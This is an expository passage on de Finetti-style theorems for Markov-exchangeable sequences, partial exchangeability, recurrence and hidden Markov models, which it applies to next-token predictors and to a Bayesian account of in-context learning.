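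The mixing measure is unique only for the rows that a run uses. Fortini, Ladelli and colleagues (2002), in *On mixtures of distributions of Markov chains*, give an example with two symbols. If the process starts at 1 and the table gives probability one to staying there, the process never visits 2. The row for 2 can then contain any probabilities without affecting the law. They make the measure unique by adding an artificial symbol that stands for "never visited". A predictor's law therefore does not determine what would follow a token that has no chance of appearing.

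### Sequences that never return

A process that emits 0 three times and then 1 forever is Markov exchangeable. Its first five symbols are 00011, the only string that starts with 0 and has two transitions from 0 to 0, one from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 1. Every other prefix is likewise the only string with its first symbol and transition counts, so the condition never requires a possible string and an impossible one to have equal probability.

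Yet no mixture of Markov chains produces this process. If $\theta$ is the probability that 0 follows 0, the probability of starting with exactly three 0s, given a first 0, is $\theta^2(1-\theta)$. This is at most 4/27, or about 0.15, and averaging over transition tables cannot raise it above that, but this process starts with exactly three 0s with probability one. In a Markov chain, the probability of leaving a state does not depend on how long the chain has been there, whereas in this process it does.

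The proof fails at the step that cuts the sequence into blocks. The only blocks are 0, 0 and an endless 0111…, and we cannot swap the last one with the others because nothing can come after it. Di Cecco's *On the extendibility of partially and Markov exchangeable binary sequences* (2009) notes that de Finetti had apparently hoped to characterise mixtures of Markov chains by the usual passage from finite sequences to infinite ones. Diaconis and Freedman showed that this argument fails for mixtures of transient chains, which leave some states and never return.

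If the process returned to the 0s, it would not be Markov exchangeable. Suppose it emits three 0s, then a 1, then three 0s again, and so on. Then 00010001 can occur but 00100001 cannot, though both start with 0 and have the same transition counts. The original process is Markov exchangeable only because it goes through the 0s once.

Many texts go through their stages once, as a scientific article does with its abstract, introduction, methods and results. Labeling each sentence with its section gives a string such as AAIIIMMMRR. Whatever the lengths of the sections, no other string has the same first label and the same transition counts. Any law over such strings is therefore Markov exchangeable, even one in which every introduction is exactly twenty sentences long. Because the symmetry holds automatically here, it gives no evidence of a latent table. A mixture of Markov chains could not make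 twenty sentences the most common section length, because for any table the probability that a section lasts $n$ sentences never rises as $n$ grows.

Without recurrence, even a mixture of Markov chains may not have a unique description. Suppose a text opens with the symbol 0 and then consists entirely of 1s or entirely of 2s, each with probability one half. A single transition table in which 0 leads to 1 or 2 with equal probability gives this law. Choosing at the start, with equal probability, between a table in which 0 always leads to 1 and a table in which 0 always leads to 2 gives the same law. If 1 stands for a recipe and 2 for a court judgment, the law doesn't determine whether the kind of document was fixed before the opening symbol or just after it.

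Fortini and Petrone report a more general result of Diaconis and Freedman, that every Markov exchangeable process is a mixture of recurrent Markov chains, processes that pass through a string of transient states and then continue as recurrent chains, and processes that visit no state infinitely often. With a finite vocabulary, some symbol must occur infinitely often, which excludes the last kind, so a Markov exchangeable law can differ from a mixture of recurrent chains only in its opening. The continuation after any given beginning is still Markov exchangeable, and if it is certain to return to its own first symbol infinitely often, it is a mixture of recurrent chains. Stationarity can replace recurrence as the condition. A sequence is stationary if its probabilities are the same wherever one starts to read, and Zaman (1986), in *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov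 Exchangeability*, starts from the fact that a stationary, Markov exchangeable sequence is a mixture of Markov chains.

Fortini and Petrone give a test for recurrence that uses only next-symbol probabilities. The test adds up, over all steps, the probability that the next symbol is the starting symbol. If this sum is infinite with probability one, the process is recurrent, and for a Markov exchangeable process the converse also holds. For three 0s followed by 1s forever, the sum after the first symbol is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + …, which stops at 2. Under the counting rule with one ball of each colour, the probability of a 0 at step $n$ is at least $1/(n+2)$, and these fractions sum to infinity, so the process is recurrent. A predictor that always gives the starting token at least some fixed positive probability also passes. Positive probabilities alone are not enough, because their sum can be finite.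 For example, 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … stays below 1.

The recurrence test applies to infinite sequences. A predictor that gives the opening token a probability of one in a billion at every step is recurrent, but it will almost never return to that token within a text of a thousand tokens, so the theorem is of little use for such a text.

### The successor array

De Finetti had a different symmetry in mind for Markov chains. It uses a table whose row for symbol $i$ lists, in order, the symbols that followed each visit to $i$. This is the *successor array*. For the two strings it reads:

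| String | Successors of 0 | Successors of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00101 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 01001 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |

The first symbol and the array together determine the sequence. For example, 00101 starts at 0. The first entry in row 0 gives the second symbol, 0, and the next entry in that row gives the third, 1. The first entry in row 1 then gives the fourth symbol, 0, and the last entry in row 0 gives the fifth, 1.

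A sequence is *partially exchangeable* if the law of its successor array stays the same when we permute the entries within each row, possibly using a different permutation for each row. Diaconis and Freedman used "partially exchangeable" for what later authors call Markov exchangeable, and Prosdocimi and Finesso (2018), in *Countable Partially Exchangeable Mixtures*, warn that both meanings are in use.

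Swapping the first two entries of row 0 turns 00101 into 01001. Fortini and colleagues prove that, for a finite string, reordering the entries within rows always gives a string with the same first symbol and transition counts, provided the last entry of each row stays in place. If we instead move the last entry of row 0, to get 1, 1, 0, the string stops at 0101 because row 1 has no more entries, leaving a 0 in row 0 unused. Infinite rows have no last entry, which is one reason the theorem is simpler for infinite sequences.

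De Finetti had already extended his theorem to several sequences at once, where order is irrelevant within each sequence but the sequences may differ from one another. Each sequence then has its own hidden distribution, and all entries are independent given these distributions. If the sequences are the rows of the successor array, the hidden distribution for row $i$ is row $i$ of a latent transition table. Given the table, the probability of the original sequence is the product of one table entry for each step, so the sequence is a Markov chain.

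De Finetti conjectured in 1959 that this symmetry characterises mixtures of Markov chains among processes that visit all their states infinitely often. Fortini and colleagues proved it in 2002. They also showed that a sequence is partially exchangeable if and only if it is recurrent and Markov exchangeable, so de Finetti's condition already implies recurrence.

The process with three 0s and then only 1s shows why. Its row for 0 begins 0, 0, 1. The process never visits 0 again, so Fortini and colleagues fill the rest of the row with a marker for "no visit". Some permutations of the row put the marker first, which would mean that nothing followed the first 0. That is impossible in an infinite sequence. Permuting the row therefore changes the array's law, so the process is not partially exchangeable.

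They also give a random example. A process starts at 0, continues with either 1, 0, 0 or 0, 1, 0, each with probability one half, and then emits 2 for ever. The two possible beginnings, 0100 and 0010, have the same transition counts and the same probability, so the process is Markov exchangeable. But the successors of 0 are not exchangeable. They begin 1, 0, 2 with probability one half and 1, 2, 0 with probability zero, because 2 can only follow the last 0.

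The array is easier to think about than transition counts when deciding whether to make the assumption. Fortini and colleagues suggest that the assumption is reasonable when the previous outcome is a relevant attribute of an observation and the order in time of observations that share that attribute doesn't matter. For text, this would mean that the words that follow "the" in a document come in no particular order. That is not true of a detective story, where "the body" tends to appear before "the arrest". The assumption is more plausible for a list of short, unrelated notices, where grammar restricts what can follow a word and there is no plot.

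Fortini and colleagues extend their result to symbols of a general kind by sorting them into countably many classes and keeping one row for each class. Each entry in a row is the full symbol that followed a member of that class. Whole sentences almost never repeat, so an array with one row per sentence would have almost nothing in each row. In an interview, we could instead sort sentences into questions and answers. Partial exchangeability then yields two hidden distributions over complete sentences, one for what follows a question and one for what follows an answer.

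### Conditions on next-token probabilities

To check Markov exchangeability from the definition, one would compare the probabilities of whole sequences. Fortini and Petrone found conditions that apply to a predictor's next-symbol probabilities. They are:

- (a) the probability of the next symbol depends on the past only through the first symbol, the transition counts and the latest symbol;
- (b) after any past that ends in $i$, two continuations that leave $i$ and return to it twice are equally probable if they differ only in which excursion came first, in certain simple cases where the excursions have no symbols in common outside a shared final stretch.

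A process is Markov exchangeable if and only if it meets both conditions. For a process of 0s and 1s, condition (b) is that, after any past ending in 0, the continuation 1…1 0 0 is as probable as 0 1…1 0, and that the same holds with 0 and 1 swapped.

Condition (a) alone does not guarantee Markov exchangeability. A predictor that ignores the past and assigns probability 0.5 to a 1 at the second position and 0.9 at every later one meets condition (a), because the transition counts determine the position. But 00101 and 01001 have the same transition counts, and after a first 0 their remaining symbols have different probabilities, 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0405 for 00101 and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0045 for 01001. If the forecast changes after the first position instead, as in the previous section's example, the predictor is Markov exchangeable, because it is a single Markov chain whose transition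 matrix has two identical rows, with a different distribution for the first symbol.

The check becomes easier if the forecast after $i$ depends only on the earlier transitions out of $i$. Write $T_{i\cdot}$ for the list of those counts, and $T_{i\cdot}+e_u$ for the same list with one more transition to $u$. Then the process is Markov exchangeable if and only if, for all symbols $i$, $u$ and $v$,

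$$p(u\mid i,T_{i\cdot})\,p(v\mid i,T_{i\cdot}+e_u)=p(v\mid i,T_{i\cdot})\,p(u\mid i,T_{i\cdot}+e_v).$$

This is the order condition for exchangeable predictors, applied to each row. The counting rule satisfies it because each row grows by one observation at a time and the numerators are the same in either order.

Fortini and Petrone show that, for a mixture of recurrent chains, the forecast after $i$ depends only on past transitions out of $i$ if and only if the rows of the hidden table are independent under the prior. Suppose a drawer contains two transition tables instead of two coins. In one, each symbol repeats with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. Someone picks a table at random and produces 0001. Given its first symbol, this sequence has probability 0.081 under the first table and 0.009 under the second, so the probability of the first table rises to 0.9. The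 probability of another 1 is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, although nothing has yet followed a 1. With independent uniform rows, this probability would still be 0.5.

Independent rows would be a poor assumption for text. A predictor with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need to learn 50,000 rows separately, and the first time a token appeared in a document, nothing earlier in the document would help predict what follows. But a few words of French can change what a reader expects after almost any word. If the latent of a text is a transition table, the prior over it must link the rows, and a topic or a language is one way to describe the link.

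In an *edge-reinforced random walk*, a walker moves between points along edges, choosing each edge with probability proportional to its weight, and crossing an edge in either direction raises its weight by one. Suppose an edge joins two points, 0 and 1, each point also has a loop back to itself, and all weights start at one. When the walker first goes from 0 to 1, the weight of the edge rises to two, so the probability of going straight back is 2/3 instead of 1/2. The transition from 0 to 1 counts as evidence about the transition from 1 to 0, even though the walker has never left 1. On a finite graph this walk is a mixture of reversible Markov chains, which in equilibrium have the same law when run backwards.

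Fortini and Petrone propose a more flexible scheme, in which edges have colours and crossing an edge strengthens both the edge and its colour. For text, the points could be words and the colours the kinds of word that come next. If all prepositions share the colours "article", "name" and "number", then seeing "of the" raises the probability of an article after "in". The scheme is Markov exchangeable if any two points have either the same set of outgoing colours or none in common. It is also recurrent if the vocabulary is finite and the initial weights let the walk get from any point to any other. The theorem then yields a latent table in which each row combines a shared distribution over colours with a separate distribution over the words of each colour. The rule for predicting the next word determines the prior over these tables, so the prior does not have to be specified separately.

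### Longer memory and stages of varying length

In a chain of order $k$, the next symbol depends on the last $k$ symbols. Treating each window of $k$ symbols as a state turns it into an ordinary Markov chain, so the theorem also applies here. A law is Markov exchangeable of order $k$ if it gives equal probability to sequences with the same first $k$ symbols and the same count of each string of $k+1$ symbols. For example, 000100 and 001000 both start with 00, and each contains 000, 001, 010 and 100 once, so a law that is Markov exchangeable of order two must give them equal probability. If the first window returns infinitely often, such a law is a mixture of chains of order $k$. *Nonparametric Bayesian assessment of the order of dependence for binary sequences* (2004) uses this representation for sequences of 0s and 1s and infers the order from the data.

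Raising $k$ weakens the condition, because fewer pairs of sequences have matching counts. The strings 00101 and 01001 begin with different pairs, so a law of order two may give them different probabilities. The weaker condition is more realistic for text, but its latent is less informative. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table of order one has 2.5 billion entries and a table of order two has 125 trillion. In the sentence about the key, the verb has to agree with a noun several words back, and a longer phrase between them can put the noun outside any fixed window.

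Evidence for a latent table of order $k$ can come only from texts in which some window of $k$ tokens occurs more than once. If no window repeats, no other text has the same first window and the same counts, so the exchangeability condition places no constraint on that text and any predictor would pass the test on it. For large $k$, this is true of most short texts.

Language models can take only a limited number of tokens, their context, into account. A model that always uses only the last $k$ tokens is a single Markov chain of order $k$ once its context is full. Its table is fixed, so the mixing measure puts all its weight on that table. If the model also gives every token positive probability after every window, the long-run token frequencies are the same in every infinite run. No topic then stays fixed forever, though the model may keep to one for many pages. Whether a mixture with a static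 topic is a useful description of such a model depends on the model's behaviour over the lengths of text that people use.

In a Markov chain, the chance of leaving a state is the same however long the process has been there. *Semi-Markov* processes relax this assumption. A semi-Markov process chooses its next state and the time it spends in the current one together, from a distribution that depends on the current state, and the times can have any distribution. The source that alternates three 0s with a single 1 is not a mixture of Markov chains, but it is a semi-Markov process in which 0 always lasts three steps.

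Epifani, Fortini and Ladelli (2002), in *A characterization for mixtures of semi-Markov processes*, extend the successor array to semi-Markov processes. Each entry pairs the next state with the time spent in the current state before moving there. The process is a mixture of recurrent semi-Markov processes if and only if permuting the pairs within each row leaves the law of the array unchanged. As with ordinary chains, this symmetry guarantees recurrence, and the mixing measure is unique.

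To obtain a mixture of Markov processes in continuous time, Epifani and colleagues need two further conditions. It must be possible to permute the next states and the times separately, and the probability of a set of times spent in one state must depend only on their number and their total. For example, stays of one, two and six minutes must be as probable as three stays of three minutes each. This forces the times to follow an exponential distribution, in which short stays are the most probable.

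In a conversation transcript, for example, the states are the speakers and the time spent in a state is the number of words in the turn. If the pairs of next speaker and turn length are exchangeable for each speaker, the theorem provides a latent that stays fixed for the whole conversation, made up of a joint distribution for each speaker over how long that person talks and who talks next. This may be a fair approximation for an interview that works through a list of topics, but in an argument that gets more heated, the turns get shorter, so the order of the pairs matters.

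Prosdocimi and Finesso, like Fortini and colleagues, define the array using symbols that appear in the sequence, so a reader can tell which row each entry belongs to. The speakers' names in a transcript are symbols of this kind. The stages of a story or the steps of an argument usually have no labels, and without labels there is no array to permute.

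## When a mixture is also a hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is the natural model for a text whose stages carry no labels. Its latent state changes along the sequence, whereas the latent variable in a mixture, such as a coin's bias or a transition table, stays fixed. Some probability laws can be described both ways. *Exchangeable Processes which are Functions of Stationary Markov Chains* (Dharmadhikari, 1964) determines when this happens for exchangeable sequences. As Prosdocimi and Finesso state the result, an exchangeable sequence is a countable mixture of independent draws if and only if it is an HMM with a recurrent hidden chain.

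A mixture is countable if we can number its components 1, 2, 3 and so on, whether or not the list ends. The drawer with two coins is a countable mixture, but a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is not, because the drawn bias has probability zero of being on any given list. The hidden chain is recurrent if it is certain to return to every state it can start in. A recurrent chain can have several *classes*, which are groups of states that the chain never moves between. A lamp that never switches has two classes of one state each. Dharmadhikari assumed a stationary hidden chain, but Prosdocimi and Finesso point out that recurrence is enough for the proof.

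The set of hidden states must also be countable. If a hidden state could be any number between 0 and 1, every mixture of coins would be an HMM whose state is the coin's bias and never changes, and the theorem would be trivial.

### Taking the movement out of an exchangeable HMM

We can turn a countable mixture into an HMM by using the component's label as the hidden state and keeping it fixed, as in the example of the two coins, where the lamp never switches.

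The other direction starts from an HMM whose hidden state may change and whose symbols are exchangeable. Suppose someone picks one of the two coins and tosses it repeatedly, alternating hands and starting with the left. The hidden state records the coin and the hand, so there are four states, and the state changes at every toss. The hand has no effect on the outcome, so the tosses are still exchangeable.

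The proof is easiest to follow with finitely many hidden states. In an exchangeable sequence, the symbols at positions 1, 2 and 3 have the same joint distribution as those at positions 1, 51 and 901. An HMM with transition matrix $P$ uses $P$ twice to calculate the first distribution, and $P^{50}$ and $P^{850}$ to calculate the second. Since all such choices of positions give the same answer, we can put an average of many powers in place of $P$, and in the limit

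$$P^*=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}P^k,$$

without changing the law. The entry of $P^*$ for states $i$ and $j$ is the share of time that a chain started in $i$ spends in $j$ in the long run. Within a class, this share doesn't depend on the starting state, so all rows of $P^*$ that belong to one class are identical. A chain that moves by $P^*$ draws a new state from the same distribution at every step and remembers nothing except its class. For the coins, the strict alternation of hands becomes a random choice of hand at each toss, and the choice of coin stays as it was.

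The symbols are now independent given the class. If $p_c$ is the long-run share of state $c$ in class $h$, and $E(c,x)$ is the probability that state $c$ gives symbol $x$, each symbol has the distribution

$$F_h(x)=\sum_{c\in h}p_c\,E(c,x).$$

The fixed latent is therefore the class of the hidden chain, and a chain with a single class can produce only one component. If the coin goes back in the drawer after every toss, the hidden state keeps moving between the two coins, so both belong to one class and the tosses follow the law of a single fair coin.

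### A hidden label and a visible symbol

Prosdocimi and Finesso extend the theorem to Markov chains. They prove that a partially exchangeable sequence with a known first symbol is a countable mixture of Markov chains if and only if it is an HMM with a recurrent hidden chain.

To write the mixture as an HMM, they let the hidden state be a pair made up of the current symbol and the label of the component. Take again the drawer with two transition tables, whose repeat probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If we put the pairs in the order (0, first table), (1, first table), (0, second table), (1, second table), the transition matrix of the hidden chain is

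$$\mathbf P=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1&0&0\\0.1&0.9&0&0\\0&0&0.1&0.9\\0&0&0.9&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each state outputs the symbol it contains. The blocks of zeros prevent moves between the tables, so the label never changes. If the sequence starts with 0, the chain starts in the first or third state with probability one half each. Only two hidden paths can produce 0001, one for each label, and their probabilities add up to 0.5 × 0.081 + 0.5 × 0.009 = 0.045, the same as under the mixture. The probabilities match for every string because the sum over hidden paths reduces to a sum over labels. The hidden chain is recurrent because every table in a partially exchangeable mixture is recurrent.

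For the converse, we start with a partially exchangeable sequence from an HMM with a recurrent hidden chain. We pick a symbol $i$ and note the hidden state immediately after each visit to $i$. These states form a Markov chain, since the future of the HMM depends on its past only through the current hidden state, and Prosdocimi and Finesso show that this chain is also recurrent. It emits the successors of $i$ with the emission probabilities of the original HMM, so row $i$ of the successor array is an HMM with a recurrent hidden chain. The row is also exchangeable, so by Dharmadhikari's theorem it is a countable mixture of i.i.d. sequences. Each row of the latent transition table therefore has countably many possible values, and so does the whole table when the vocabulary is finite.

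Any such HMM therefore has an equivalent form whose hidden state consists of the current symbol, which is observed, and a label that stays fixed for the whole sequence. Only the label has to be inferred, so the belief state reduces to a posterior over labels. If the hidden states form one class and the symbols are partially exchangeable, the sequence is an ordinary Markov chain, even if there are a thousand of them. With a finite vocabulary, the mixture is finite exactly when some finite hidden chain can produce it.

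For sentences or real numbers, a hidden state that contained the current symbol could take uncountably many values. Prosdocimi and Finesso therefore sort the symbols into countably many kinds, and the hidden state consists of the label, the kind of the previous symbol and the kind of the current one. In the interview with questions and answers, a state might contain the label for component 3 and the information that the previous sentence was a question and the current one is an answer. The state then outputs a sentence drawn from component 3's distribution over answers to questions. Again, a reader can see every part of the state except the label.

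### An HMM with a state that has to move

We can now test whether the lamp's hidden state is needed. Suppose the reports are right with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8. As before, the lamp is equally likely to start on or off, and it stays as it is between reports with probability 0.9. The table gives the joint probability of the reports so far and the lamp's present state, for the two strings that must have equal probability under a Markov exchangeable law.

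| Reports so far | Lamp off | Lamp on | Reports so far | Lamp off | Lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4500 | 0.0500 | 0 | 0.4500 | 0.0500 |
| 00 | 0.3690 | 0.0090 | 01 | 0.0410 | 0.0810 |
| 001 | 0.0333 | 0.0405 | 010 | 0.0405 | 0.0077 |
| 0010 | 0.0306 | 0.0040 | 0100 | 0.0335 | 0.0011 |
| 00101 | 0.0028 | 0.0060 | 01001 | 0.0030 | 0.0039 |

Each entry is computed from the row above. For example, the 0.3690 for a lamp that is off after 00 is (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1) × 0.9. Adding the entries for the two states in the last row gives probabilities of about 0.00877 for 00101 and 0.00693 for 01001. These differ, so the law is not Markov exchangeable, and no mixture of Markov chains can reproduce it with any number of components. The lamp tends to stay on for several minutes at a time, so reports of 1 tend to cluster. This makes 00101 more likely, since its two 1s are closer together.

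The two strings differ in probability only when the lamp persists for a while before switching and the reports are unreliable. If the lamp never switches, both strings have probability 0.00405, because the law is a mixture of two coins. If it switches with probability 0.5, each report is a fresh toss of a fair coin and both strings have probability 1/32. If the reports are always right, they reveal the state and form a Markov chain.

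The lamp's law isn't a mixture of higher-order chains either. The lamp's hidden chain has one class, so every run has the same long-run frequencies, and a mixture of chains of order $k$ would have to consist of a single chain. The next forecast would then depend only on the last $k$ reports. But for $k=1$, the probability of another 1 is about 0.60 after 01 and 0.80 after 11, and for $k=2$ it is 0.78 after 011 and 0.81 after 111. The gap shrinks as $k$ grows but never reaches zero, because two readers who start with different belief states still have different ones after receiving the same reports. A chain of moderate order does come close to the lamp's law.

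### The urn as an HMM

The Pólya urn has the same law as a coin with a uniformly drawn bias, although its contents change with every draw. We can write it as an HMM whose hidden state records the number of red balls, the number of black balls and the colour of the latest draw. Each state outputs its latest colour. After red, red, black, the state is (3, 2, black). The chain then moves to (4, 2, red) with probability 3/5 and to (3, 3, black) with probability 2/5.

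This HMM has countably many hidden states and its symbols are exchangeable, but its law is not a countable mixture because the mixing measure is uniform over biases between 0 and 1. Dharmadhikari's theorem doesn't apply because the hidden chain is not recurrent, since the urn gains a ball at every step and can never return to an earlier state.

Recurrence therefore excludes hidden states that only keep a record of the past. In the extreme case, the state is the entire text so far. A model with this state can represent any law, but the state never recurs. The urn's record is shorter, because an exchangeable predictor needs only the counts, but it also keeps growing.

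A hidden chain with finitely many states cannot keep such a record. It may start in transient states, but it eventually enters a recurrent class and stays there. If the symbols are exchangeable, we can discard the first million without changing the law, and the rest come almost entirely from recurrent classes. Every exchangeable law that a finite HMM produces is therefore a finite mixture of independent, identically distributed draws. Markov exchangeable laws can depend on where the sequence starts, and for them transient states can rule out a mixture of Markov chains even when the hidden chain is finite. For example, an HMM with four hidden states can produce three 0s and then only 1s, but no mixture of Markov chains can.

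We can also confirm directly that the urn needs infinitely many hidden states. Under an HMM with $N$ hidden states, the probability of a beginning followed by a continuation is a sum of $N$ products, one for each state the chain could be in when the continuation starts. In each product, one factor depends only on the beginning and the other only on the continuation. A table with a row for each beginning and a column for each continuation therefore has rank at most $N$. For the urn, take runs of reds as both beginnings and continuations. The probability of $i$ reds followed by $j$ more is $1/(i+j+1)$, so the table starts

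$$\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12&\tfrac13\\[2pt]\tfrac12&\tfrac13&\tfrac14\\[2pt]\tfrac13&\tfrac14&\tfrac15\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the Hilbert matrix, which has full rank at every size, so no finite $N$ is enough. For the drawer with two coins, the corresponding table has rank two.

In general, such ranks don't determine whether a finite hidden chain exists. Fox and Rubin constructed a process with finite ranks that no finite hidden chain produces, and Dharmadhikari and Nadkarni (1970), in *Some Regular and Non-regular Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, expanded it into a class of examples. Some processes in this class come from finite chains, but only from chains with more states than the ranks suggest. Dharmadhikari and Nadkarni also proved that exchangeable processes never need these extra states.

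Suppose someone looks inside a predictor of coin tosses and finds two numbers, one that goes up by one after every 1 and another after every 0. These counts evolve like the contents of the urn, but if the forecasts follow the urn's rule, the predictor's law is that of a coin with a fixed bias. An evolving state inside a predictor is therefore no evidence of an evolving latent. For the lamp, the evidence was that 00101 and 01001 have different probabilities, which anyone can calculate from the next-token probabilities without looking inside the predictor.

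### Hidden chains with unknown tables

Some models have both a latent that stays fixed and one that moves. The infinite hidden Markov model of Beal, Ghahramani and Rasmussen (2001), in *The Infinite Hidden Markov Model*, applies the counting rule for Markov chains to the hidden chain of an HMM and sets no limit on the number of hidden states. In state $i$, the chain either repeats a transition it has made from $i$ before, with probability proportional to the number of times it made it, or consults what the paper calls an oracle. The oracle is a second set of counts shared by all states. It picks an existing state in proportion to how often it has picked it before, or creates a new one. If $T_{ij}$ counts the transitions from $i$ to $j$, $T_i$ the transitions out of $i$, and $m_j$ the number of times the oracle has picked $j$, with total $m$, the probability of moving to an existing state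 $j$ is

$$\frac{T_{ij}}{T_i+\beta}+\frac{\beta}{T_i+\beta}\cdot\frac{m_j}{m+\gamma}.$$

The weight $\beta$ controls how often the chain draws its next state from the oracle, and $\gamma$ controls how often the oracle creates a new state. A third parameter, which we can set to zero here, makes a state more likely to repeat.

Suppose both weights are 1 and the hidden states so far are 1, 2, 1, 2. The oracle supplied the first three, picking state 1 twice and state 2 once, and the last step repeated the earlier transition from 1 to 2. The chain has left state 2 once, for state 1. It now returns to state 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/4 = 0.75, stays in state 2 with probability 0.125 and moves to a new state with probability 0.125. Without an oracle, a new state would have no transitions to repeat, so the chain would keep moving to new states forever.

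Each hidden state generates its output in the same way, either repeating a symbol it has produced before or drawing one from a second oracle, so the vocabulary can also grow.

The sequence of hidden states follows a counting rule, but it is not Markov exchangeable when the states are numbered in order of appearance. The sequences 1, 2, 1, 3, 1 and 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 have the same first state and the same transition counts, but only the first is possible, because state 3 cannot appear before state 2. Fortini and Petrone (2012), in *Hierarchical reinforced urn processes*, instead give each new state a random name, such as a number drawn at random from an interval. They prove that the renamed sequence is a mixture of Markov chains, so it is Markov exchangeable. Renaming has no effect on the tokens, because a state's output doesn't depend on its name. The rows of the latent table are random variations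 on one shared distribution over states, which is the distribution that the oracle's counts approach.

The infinite HMM thus has a fixed latent, made up of the transition table and emission probabilities, and a hidden state that moves according to the table. Its growing table of counts is a record, like the urn's contents. The hidden state sequence is Markov exchangeable, but the tokens generally are not, so a test on next-token probabilities cannot check this symmetry directly.

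Forecasting is also harder than it is for an HMM with a known table. Beal and colleagues note that averaging over unknown tables makes each hidden state depend on all the earlier ones, because every transition makes the same transition more likely later. The belief state is therefore no longer a short list of probabilities that one matrix can update. They propose approximating the belief state with a particle filter, which keeps a collection of guesses at the current hidden state, each with its own table of counts.

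One experiment used 30 copies of the string ABCDEFEDCB. The string has only six different letters, but B is followed by C on the way up and by A on the way down, and the smallest HMM that predicts the sequence perfectly has ten hidden states. The procedure started with between 1 and 128 states and settled at ten in every case, occasionally moving to nine or eleven. In two other experiments, which used 800 symbols from a four-state HMM, the counts came to resemble the true probabilities. All of these sequences came from small HMMs, so the experiments tested whether the method recovers such a source, not whether text comes from one.

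The counting rule makes it easy to generate the hidden chain but leaves the prior over tables implicit. *A reversible infinite HMM using normalised random measures* (Palla, Knowles and Ghahramani, 2014) instead defines this prior explicitly. It gives every pair of hidden states a random weight, the same in both directions, and the chain moves from a state to its neighbours with probabilities proportional to these weights. The chain is therefore reversible, as physical systems at a fixed temperature often are. Because the mixing measure is explicit, the Diaconis–Freedman theorem applies immediately and the hidden chain is Markov exchangeable, but there is no longer a simple formula for the next state given the earlier ones.

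### A fixed concept and a moving state in each document

The document model of Xie and colleagues has both a fixed concept and a moving hidden state. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* joins the model's HMMs into one, whose transition matrix has the same block-diagonal shape as in Prosdocimi and Finesso's construction. But here the moving part is the place in the document, such as the nationality slot in a biography, and a reader cannot always identify it from the current token. If the tokens within a concept behave like the lamp's reports, rewriting the model as a mixture of Markov chains cannot remove the moving part, and a perfect predictor has to track both the concept and the place in the document.

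Any finite HMM with a recurrent hidden chain splits in this way. The class is a fixed latent, and the hidden state moves within it. Each class, started from its long-run distribution, is an ergodic component, a stationary source that is not a mixture of different stationary sources. The split depends on which transitions have probability zero. A lamp that switches with probability 0.001 at each step has a single class and so no fixed latent, yet it never switches in about nine out of ten runs of 100 reports.

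Xie and colleagues use their model to explain *in-context learning*, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A prompt might list "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then end with "Marie Curie was". A biography in the training documents would go on from the nationality to the occupation. The prompt jumps to another person instead, so it is very improbable under the training distribution. But each example is still evidence for the concept of a biography, and that concept makes a nationality the likely next word.

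The jumps can mislead a Bayesian predictor, because they may look less strange under a wrong concept than under the right one. Suppose that each example multiplies the odds of the right concept against a rival by 3, and each jump divides them by 2. Ten examples then raise the odds by a factor of about 58. If each jump divides the odds by 4 instead, ten examples reduce them to about a twentieth of their starting value. Xie and colleagues prove that the predictor's most probable answer converges to the best one as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives enough evidence against every rival concept. The average evidence against each rival, summed over the tokens of one example, must exceed a bound on the misleading evidence from the start of the example and the delimiter. Longer examples make this condition easier to meet, since they provide more evidence per jump.

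The theorem also assumes that the prompt's concept is among those in the training distribution and that, under this concept, every hidden state can follow every other. When two concepts are too similar to meet the theorem's condition for telling them apart, confusing them adds little error, and under further assumptions this error is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the examples.

To test this on trained networks, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, about ten million tokens, from an equal mixture of five concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, and tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When they trained a transformer on documents from only one concept, additional examples did not improve its accuracy. This fits the Bayesian account,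 because with one concept there is no fixed latent to infer. The transformer also failed on prompts from five concepts that were not in its training data, just as a Bayesian predictor cannot infer a concept that its prior excludes. Both results concern the networks' answers, so they don't show whether a network stores the concept separately.

Loss on held-out documents was a poor guide to accuracy on prompts. With a vocabulary of 50, the 12-layer transformer and the LSTM had almost the same loss, 1.33 and 1.35, but on prompts with 64 examples of ten tokens each, the transformer was right 81% of the time and the LSTM 96%. Two predictors can assign nearly the same probabilities to ordinary documents and still differ widely on texts that hardly ever occur in training. Evidence about a predictor's latents from one kind of text may therefore not apply to another.

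The order of the examples should matter little if only one hidden state can produce the delimiter. The hidden chain then starts afresh after each delimiter, so the stretches of text between delimiters are independent given the concept, and hence exchangeable, even though the tokens inside each stretch are not. With several delimiter states, which the model allows, the hidden state can carry information from one example to the next, and even a perfect predictor's output may depend on their order. Xie and colleagues took ten sets of four examples and gave a four-layer transformer all 24 orders of each set. Its accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders. They did not calculate how much a perfect predictor's accuracy would vary. The four-layer transformer was the weakest of their networks, with an accuracy of 60% compared with 96% for the LSTM, so much of the variation probably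 reflects the network's errors.

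## Finite texts and texts without these symmetries

De Finetti's theorem requires an infinite sequence, and its conclusion can be false for short ones, such as a prompt with four worked examples. If a bag holds one red and one black ball and we draw both without replacement, red then black and black then red each have probability one half, so the draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of coins gives this distribution. If $\theta$ is a coin's probability of red, a mixture gives two reds the average of $\theta^2$ and two blacks the average of $(1-\theta)^2$. Both averages would have to be zero because the bag never gives two balls of the same color, so $\theta$ would have to be 0 in every run and also 1 in every run. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, credit the example to Diaconis.

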